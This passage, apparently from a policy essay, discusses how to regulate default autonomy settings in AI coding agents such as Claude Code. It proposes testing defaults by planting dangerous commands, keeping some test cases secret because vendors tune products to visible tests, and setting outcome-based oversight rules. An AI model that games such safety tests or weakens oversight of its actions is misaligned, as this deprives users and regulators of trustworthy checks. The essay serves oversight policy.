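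Frequent updates are another problem, because a change to an agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate. Claude Code went from version 2.1.200 in early July 2026 to 2.1.277 on 18 September, or about seven version numbers a week. The essay proposes faster renewal for minor changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are minor, and a new default autonomy level clearly isn't.

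A public index is cheaper and could start sooner. The AI Agent Index already records the range of autonomy levels that Claude Code offers. It could also record each product's default mode, when the vendor last changed it, how a user can reverse the change and who pays for automated review. Vendors' documentation covers much of this, but researchers would also have to test the products, as Michael and Roesner did, because an agent may not behave as its labels suggest.

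Independent laboratories could repeat Anthropic's study by planting dangerous commands and counting how many each product's default setting stops. They would need about 1,100 commands per product to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a default that stops 89% from one that stops 85%. That is far more practical than waiting for rare accidents in hundreds of thousands of real sessions. They should also include harmless commands, so a product can't score well by blocking everything.

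Only vendors have data on what happened when they launched a new default. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act already lets the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to report on their practices. In September 2025, the FTC used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots. A similar order could require vendors to report token use, harm and how many users switched back to the old default, though the FTC might publish only a summary.

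Voluntary publication is less reliable because a vendor can leave out unfavourable results. Bengio and colleagues include auditability and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents' risks, and conclude that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. That conclusion is more notable because employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed to the report, but the report does not bind those companies.

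### Would rules preserve prompts nobody reads?

The main objection to regulating agent defaults is that lawmakers might require approval prompts and then be slow to remove them. If a 2025 law had required a person to approve every command, it could have kept manual approval in place even after auto mode did much better in Anthropic's study. Domínguez de Olazábal describes a similar problem with cookie pop-ups, where companies made consent choices hard to get through and people's frustration then became an argument for weakening privacy law.

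A rule could require a result instead of a method. For example, it could require a default to stop at least 80% of planted dangerous actions while blocking no more than 1% of harmless ones. A vendor could meet that standard with a reviewing model, better prompts, a sandbox or a combination, and could replace any of them as better options appeared. Article 14 of the AI Act already takes a similar approach, requiring effective oversight without prescribing a prompt.

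The choice of test would matter more than the exact pass mark. Auto mode would have passed an 80% threshold on Anthropic's test of clearly dangerous commands, but an early version would have failed badly on the ambiguous requests in the stress test by Ji and colleagues. Vendors would tune their products to any test they could see, so an independent body would need to keep some cases secret, replace them regularly and add new ones based on real accidents.

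Vonk objects that a default also applies to people who never thought about it, and even a default that passed every test would not answer that objection. A regulator could address it separately by requiring clear notice and an easy way to change the setting back. A compulsory prompt still makes sense for a few decisions, such as whether to buy from a seller who pays the vendor a commission, because the customer's consent matters even when the purchase is harmless.
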